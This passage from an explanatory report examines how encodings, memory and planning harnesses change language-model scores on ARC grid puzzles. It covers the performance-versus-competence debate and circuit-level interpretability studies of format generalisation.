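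Han and colleagues list four other text-based systems that scored between 95% and 100% on the public games. These systems represent frames as grids of numbers and have the model write programs. A program can find objects in a grid more reliably than a model reading digits can, so these scores are weaker evidence that the models themselves read text well.

In one game, according to ARC Prize, Astra planned its moves with notes such as "extend8 to3", where 8 was the colour number of a moving mechanism. These notes are a more direct sign, since Astra apparently treated the mechanism as an object even though it used a colour code as the name.

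Comparisons between papers give mixed evidence on whether pictures help. Sol scored 38.3% from text in OpenAI's test, with retained reasoning and compaction. It scored 65.8% in the VISTA test, with pictures and a continuous conversation, so pictures may help even when the model has a similar kind of memory. But the VISTA run also had looser limits, and the model would still have had to summarise much more often with text. A direct test would let the text and picture versions keep the same number of past frames. If the picture version still scored higher, that would mean the text itself is harder to use.

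The largest gain after the first, 24 points, came from storing every frame and letting the model inspect the stored frames. When the board reset in one game, the model retrieved four frames from the previous 22 turns to reconstruct the map. In another game, it enlarged three small blocks about 13 times to see which side of each had a purple marker. The first example involves memory and the second involves perception. Because the same step added both abilities, the gain can't be divided between them.

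The last step let the model request exact colour values, which restored some of the precision of text. This fits the results from static puzzles, where pictures helped models find rules but made individual cells harder to read.

Changing only the games' appearance could still lower scores. When Han and colleagues drew the games in three dimensions and kept the finished harness, Sol's score fell from 99.00% to 84.12% and its actions rose from 9,126 to 20,640. The rules hadn't changed, so this drop is more clearly an effect of encoding than the jump at the start. Some of the drop may have come from Sol having to explore more before the layout was clear, since RHAE penalises every extra action.

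Han and colleagues repeated the full-harness run three times and got scores between 98.90% and 99.23%. They report no repeats for the intermediate steps, so the smaller gains of 4 or 5 points are less certain than the gains of 14 and 24 points.

### Telling the model how to play

Some harnesses also give the model a strategy. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the model write the rules of a game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to search for a plan. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as a prediction is wrong.

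They compared Schema with two other setups on the public games, using the same models. The official harness scored between 1.2% and 20.2%. The companies' own coding agents, which can keep notes and run code, did much better, and Schema improved on them again:

| Model | Coding agent | Schema |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max effort | 62.3 | 96.7 |
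| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7 | 99.2 |

The models could already keep notes and run code in the coding agents, so the second improvement comes mostly from how Schema organises their work. It doesn't show that the models lacked the concepts before. To test which parts mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time, running Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the highest human action counts. The full system scored 72.9%. The score fell to 58.8% with the rules written in ordinary language instead of code, 59.2% without the planner, and 52.4% without the check on each prediction.

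A model can have the right rules and still get a low RHAE, as happened in level 5 of ls20. In this level, the player has to change a symbol to match a target, with a moving marker and limited energy. Without the planner, Opus began the level with a program that matched all 252 moves recorded so far, but it worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions. With the planner, it took 65. If the human baseline were also 65, the first attempt would score 8% and the second 100%. Judging by the score alone, a reader could think Opus had failed to learn the rules in the first attempt, when it had failed to apply them efficiently.

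VISTA's prompt also includes some strategy, with instructions to finish in as few actions as possible, predict the result of each action and revise the model's account of the game. The official prompt gives only the goal of winning, and according to OpenAI, the models in its test had no information about how they would be scored. Part of VISTA's gain could therefore come from telling the model what RHAE rewards.

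Frieder combined memory and strategy in a system small enough to run on one graphics card. The system tests ideas about a game in short batches of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts. With it, an open-source language model scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games. A high score therefore doesn't require a frontier model, but the result doesn't show how much the files contributed compared with the rest of the design.

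### Public games and training exposure

The VISTA and Schema scores all come from the 25 public games, which the Foundation refuses to use for its official leaderboard. These games are easier, and developers can study them while designing a harness. To demonstrate the problem, the Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves.

Developers can also rerun games that went badly. When a game scored below 80% in the first Schema results, Zeng and colleagues reran it with a stronger model or effort setting and kept the higher score. The later Schema figures in the table above each come from a single configuration.

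Han and colleagues note that the models they tested came out after the public games, so the games could have been in the training data. Prior exposure can't by itself explain why the same model scores 13% with one harness and 99% with another, but its effect could depend on the interface. A model that had read about a game might recognise it more easily from a picture, or might need a longer memory before that knowledge became useful.

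The Astra comparison is much less open to this objection because it used semi-private games. Outside companies run the models on those games, so there is a small risk of leaks, but Astra would have had access to a leaked game with either harness. Han and colleagues describe the private games as a stronger test of VISTA. They also tried VISTA on 39 questions about mazes and tangled lines, each of which used a single picture and required no memory between turns. Sol's accuracy rose from 41.0% when it answered at once to 63.2% when it could enlarge parts of the picture and read exact colours. People scored about 92%.

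## What can these comparisons not establish?

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score with the official harness clearly understated what the model could do. But every test on a grid task uses some format, including the tests where the model scored higher. This limits what comparing formats can show about the concepts behind the answers.

### Why no test is free of format

The score on a grid task is *p* × *r* × *a*, the product of perception, rule induction and rule application. If a new encoding changes the score from *S* to *S*′, then:

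*S*′ / *S* = (*p*′ / *p*) × (*r*′ / *r*) × (*a*′ / *a*)

The experiment measures only the left side, and any three ratios with the right product will fit it.

Suppose a model has *p* = 0.95, *r* = 0.60 and *a* = 0.95 with digits, so it scores 54%. Pictures make shapes easier to recognise, so *r* rises to 0.80, but they make exact grids harder to produce, so *a* falls to 0.70. The score is now 53%, or about four fewer tasks solved out of 400. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the encoding made no difference, even though the model found rules a third more often with pictures and applied them about a quarter less reliably.

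In the ConceptARC results of Beger and colleagues, two steps changed together. With Python and medium effort, o3 stated the intended rule 30% less often from images than from text, and once it had stated the rule, it was 47% less likely to produce the right grid. Worse perception could have lowered both figures, because misreading a demonstration makes the rule harder to find and misreading the test grid spoils the output. The two figures therefore don't separate the effects of perceiving the grids, finding the rule and applying it.

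Researchers can try to test each step alone, but each test has its own format. A model has to write out a grid to copy it and put a rule into words to state it. A description meant to help only with perception can also reveal part of the rule. Writing the rule as a program avoids the ambiguity of words but requires programming skill. These tests can still rule out explanations, but none of them measures understanding of the concept alone.

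### The case for fair comparison

Psychologists faced this problem with infants long before language models existed. Babies watching a puppet show stare longer when an unsupported object floats than when it rests on a surface, so they apparently expect things to fall. When they drop their toys, the cause is apparently poor control of their hands rather than ignorance that things fall.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses this example to argue that researchers should take the same care with machines. He suggests giving machines human limitations, giving people machine limitations, or giving each a suitable version of the task. In one of his cases, image-recognition networks confidently label patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People would never describe the patterns that way, but the networks could answer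 only from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, people agreed with the networks more often than by chance.

For grid tasks, these suggestions lead to different experiments. Giving people a machine's limitations would mean showing them the grids as digits, which nobody seems to have done with ARC. This would test whether people make the same mistakes as models under the same conditions. Giving each solver a suitable format would mean pictures for people and text for models, roughly as in the ConceptARC comparison. That would test whether models can match people when both have a format they handle well.

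A fair comparison can also confirm that a difference is real. Firestone describes nine image-recognition networks that performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. The task had only two possible answers, and neither blurred vision nor an awkward response format could explain the failure. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not reliably above chance after a million. Those networks are old, but the case shows that fair comparisons do not excuse every failure.

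Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much the form of the answer matters. They tested 13 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on the digit matrices of Webb, Holyoak and Lu. In one condition, the model had to write the missing digits. In the other, it only had to assign the right answer the highest probability among a fixed set of answers. Models generally did better in the second condition, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. The gap was also larger early in the training of one model, OLMo 7B, so a researcher who looked only at written answers would have concluded that the ability appeared later than it did.

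Guessing could explain part of this. A model that guesses will sometimes choose the right option but will hardly ever write the right digits, so weak models gain most from having options. However, Hu and Frank found a similar pattern for judgements of grammar, which guessing can't explain because it gives 50% under both methods. The evidence for that pattern was weaker (*p* = 0.046).

They also distinguish the demands of a task from its difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic problem harder, while turning it into a word problem adds a demand unrelated to arithmetic. In a grid task, a rule with more steps adds difficulty, while having to write 900 cells adds a demand. If the pattern in the digit matrices also holds for ARC, a small model's failure is weaker evidence of a missing concept than a large model's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example from psychology,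 in which a model that can't answer a question about someone's false belief in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the correct completion.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence unevenly, looking for tricks that could explain a model's successes but seldom for obstacles that could explain its failures. Their best example is a study by Lakretz and colleagues, which found that people did better than language models on sentences with nested clauses, where a verb has to agree with a distant subject. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given the test sentences with no preparation. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences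 with deeper nesting than people had attempted.

Researchers may also treat slips unevenly. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is right to ignore performance errors when judging people's competence but count them when judging models. On ConceptARC, a person who copies an object correctly and then deletes the original has probably understood the rule. A model that finds the intended rule but misplaces one cell should be judged the same way.

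Millière and Rathkopf also object to treating a method as inferior because people don't use it. They count a model as competent at addition if it has learned a general way to add, even one that differs from ours, but not if it looks up memorised sums. By that standard, an unintended rule on ConceptARC isn't a failure merely because people wouldn't use it. Many such rules still fail on the new grid because they don't generalise.

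### The case for counting format as part of the ability

The opposing view is that a solver who really has a concept can use it in more than one format. Anyone who can work out 2 + 5 can also work out "two plus five" without learning arithmetic again. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) start from this example and treat whether a model has a capability as a question of how well it generalises.

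On this view, GPT-4 didn't have a concept of filling, because it could fill horizontal objects but hardly any vertical ones. Chollet's account of intelligence as efficient learning also supports this view, since an unfamiliar encoding is one more thing to learn. If researchers remove everything unfamiliar to make the test fair, they may also remove what they wanted to measure.

Supporters of fair comparison can reply that people's concepts depend on format too. De Varda and colleagues limit the example to languages a person knows. Someone who can't read Spanish will fail at "dos más cinco" but can still add. Most people would probably also struggle to find a square in a string of 900 digits, and nobody would conclude that they lack the concept of a square. A fair test of generality therefore has to use formats that the solver can read and write, and a comprehension check tests whether it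 can.

But this reply makes it easy to explain away any failure. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and someone has to decide which conditions are ideal. Object lists let GPT-4 solve nearly all the vertical Fill tasks, but they count as a fair condition only if finding objects isn't part of the ability being tested.

Millière and Rathkopf propose that a task demand is a separate obstacle if the failure comes from parts of the system that don't contribute to its normal successes. This criterion works for an animal that fails a mirror test because it has no interest in removing a mark from its body. It is hard to apply to grid tasks, because a model has to read and write the grid whether it succeeds or fails.

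Much of the disagreement is about which claim the score should support. A company that wants to use a model on data in unfamiliar formats should count a low score in full, whatever caused it. A researcher who wants to say that the model lacks the concept "inside" has to show that it could handle the format. If a model recovers with practice in the new format, the format was probably the obstacle. But the amount of practice it needed also measures how well it adapts, so researchers should report both that amount and the score after practice.

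### Is ARC unfair to language models?

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, from May 2026, Konstantine Arkoudas and Serafim Batzoglou question whether it is fair for ARC to leave out language. They argue that language isn't specialised knowledge like chemistry. Nearly all people have it, and much of human reasoning depends on it, including most of science and mathematics. Vision gives people a large advantage, because evolution has had about 500 million years to shape it, and people group coloured cells into objects without effort. A test that removes language to be fair to people could therefore be unfair to language models.

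They compare this with intelligence testing during the First World War, when the US Army wanted tests for recruits who were illiterate or born abroad, because a test in English would have been unfair to them. They say it is similarly unfair to give a visual test to someone with impaired sight.

The comparison to a person with poor sight fits models that receive pictures better than models that receive text. Most ARC evaluations give the model digits instead of a picture, which is more like hearing the colour of every cell read out row by row. The listener has all the information but still has to rebuild the shapes. The digits are text, but they aren't language in the sense that matters to Arkoudas and Batzoglou, because they don't name objects or relations.

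Part of their evidence is also out of date. They cite Wang and colleagues' finding that most failures began with misreading, but newer models read small grids far better. The best systems now solve about nine in ten ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so the lack of language can't be much of a barrier for them, although high scores don't prove that a test is fair.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also note that many of the strongest ARC systems turn the puzzle into a program, and that language models have trained on huge amounts of Python. This partly weakens the charge of unfairness, because such a system brings a kind of language back into the test and may have an advantage over people. A model that has to write the grid directly gets less help from this training. Whether ARC disadvantages or favors language models therefore depends on how they are allowed to answer.

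Their narrower criticism is stronger. ARC tests reasoning about visible patterns, while concepts such as justice or natural selection depend on things that can't be seen in a grid. They also point out that Chollet's original paper gave no evidence that ARC scores correlate with general measures of intelligence, and they know of none since. We could infer little about a model's ability to reason in words from its failure on ARC, even in a perfectly fair format, or from its success.

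### Does looking inside a model help?

If answers always depend on format, researchers might instead check whether a model uses the same internal mechanisms in two formats. De Varda and colleagues did this for arithmetic in September 2026. They gave 13 open models 2,000 addition and subtraction problems written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, such as "44 + 22 =" and "forty-four plus twenty-two equals".

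To find the units that mattered, they paired each problem with one in which the signs were reversed, such as 44 − 22. They then estimated how much the model's preference between its two answers would change if a single unit took the value it had on the other problem. This method, called attribution patching, uses an approximation that avoids rerunning the model for every unit. For each format, the researchers kept the 1% of units with the largest effects and called them a circuit. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of units in both, divided by the number in either:

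| Format | Median accuracy (%) | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 87.4 | | |
| English | 36.4 | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9 | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8 | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means that the digit and English circuits shared about a quarter of their units. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005. Models with more overlap tended to solve more of the English problems, but with only 13 models, the correlation of 0.75 is imprecise, with a standard 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.92. Some other difference between the models might also explain why the better ones had both higher accuracy and more overlap.

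Comparisons within each model are less open to that objection. In 12 of the 13 models, the digit circuit was significantly more active on English problems the model solved than on those it got wrong. Models almost always failed when the circuit was barely active, but could also fail when it was active, so circuit activity predicted failure more reliably than success.

Researchers could apply the same method to grid tasks by checking whether a model that solves a puzzle with digits uses the same units when symbols replace them. Little overlap would suggest that the model's usual way of solving the puzzle doesn't carry over, but it wouldn't show why. The model might lack a general concept, or it might misread the symbols before it can apply the concept. De Varda and colleagues also say that they identified which units were involved, but not what those units compute. Their models gave short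 answers without reasoning first, which is very different from working through an ARC puzzle and writing a whole grid.

In October 2026, *Matching Object or Relation?* by Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues tested vision-language models on a problem closer to grid tasks. The models saw two sample images with the same nonsense label and had to choose which of two further images should share it. For example, each sample might show a small shape, a large one and another small one. One candidate repeated that pattern with new shapes and colours, while the other reused objects from the samples in a different pattern. Either choice is defensible, much as an unintended rule can fit an ARC demonstration. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4 chose the image with the matching pattern every time, while GPT-5.4-mini chose it only 32% of the time.

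The researchers compared how each layer of open models represented the four images. In models that usually chose the pattern, early layers represented images with the same objects as similar, and later layers represented images with the same pattern as similar. To test whether this affected the choice, the researchers examined attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the input. They replaced one head's output at a time with that head's output from a trial in which the candidates had swapped places. Only a few heads had much effect. Switching off the three heads that most supported choosing the pattern in Gemma-4-26B reduced the share of pattern choices from 100% to 50%, the level expected by chance.

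They then switched off the same heads while the model solved ARC-AGI-1 tasks from images. The share of correct cells fell more than when they switched off three random heads, and the same happened in a larger Gemma model with its own set of heads. This is the most direct evidence that heads used for matching relations also contribute to solving ARC tasks. But the test covered only 66 tasks for one model and 80 for the other. It also counted correct cells, because Gemma-4-26B solved only about 23% of the tasks exactly with all its heads working, and a model can get many cells right by copying the background. Random heads are also a weak control, since most heads had little effect on the matching task. A stricter control would switch off heads that are equally important for another image task.

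A model with a damaged circuit doesn't necessarily lack the ability that circuit supports. When Gemma-4-26B reasoned step by step before answering, it chose the pattern 100% of the time even with the three heads switched off, so it evidently had another way to find the relation. Most leading systems reason at length on ARC, so studying the heads behind a quick answer may reveal little about how those systems solve a puzzle.

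Firestone warns that limits on a model's input can mislead researchers who study its internal representations, just as they mislead those who study its behaviour. If an encoding blurs two cells together, the later layers will represent the wrong grid, and a researcher could mistake that for a failure to represent the relation being studied.

### Practical limits

Many of these comparisons use only one run per task. If a model scores about 50% on 400 tasks in each of two separate tests, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 7 points. With 120 tasks, the size of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set, the difference could be up to about 13 points. Using the same tasks in both encodings usually narrows this margin, but a gain of 2 or 3 points from a single run is still weak evidence. Beger and colleagues also found that the rules models generate for ConceptARC tasks vary from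 run to run.

Researchers also have limited access to the models that matter most. Hu and Frank left out closed models because the companies' interfaces didn't provide the probabilities they needed. Minegishi and colleagues could test the choices of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 but not their internal activity. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many tokens its "low" and "medium" effort levels allow, so Beger and colleagues could only roughly match the settings of other companies' models to o3's.

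Unknown training data is a particular problem for comparisons between encodings. ARC's public tasks have circulated for years as rows of digits, so exposure probably helps models more with digits than with other symbols. If scores drop when symbols replace the digits, this exposure is one of several possible causes. The problem is harder to dismiss for ARC than for Hu and Frank, who accept that their models may have trained on some of the test questions but see no reason why exposure would favour one of the two ways of asking they compare. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to know how often a model had trained on each format, and companies rarely publish that much detail.

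New puzzles avoid this problem for a while. But if researchers publish the puzzles or a new set of symbols so that others can check the results, developers can train on them. Keeping the puzzles private prevents outsiders from checking them for ambiguous rules or helpful coincidences, and researchers who test a closed model must still send them to the company that runs it. A program that generates fresh puzzles only partly helps, because developers with a copy can train on puzzles of the same kinds.
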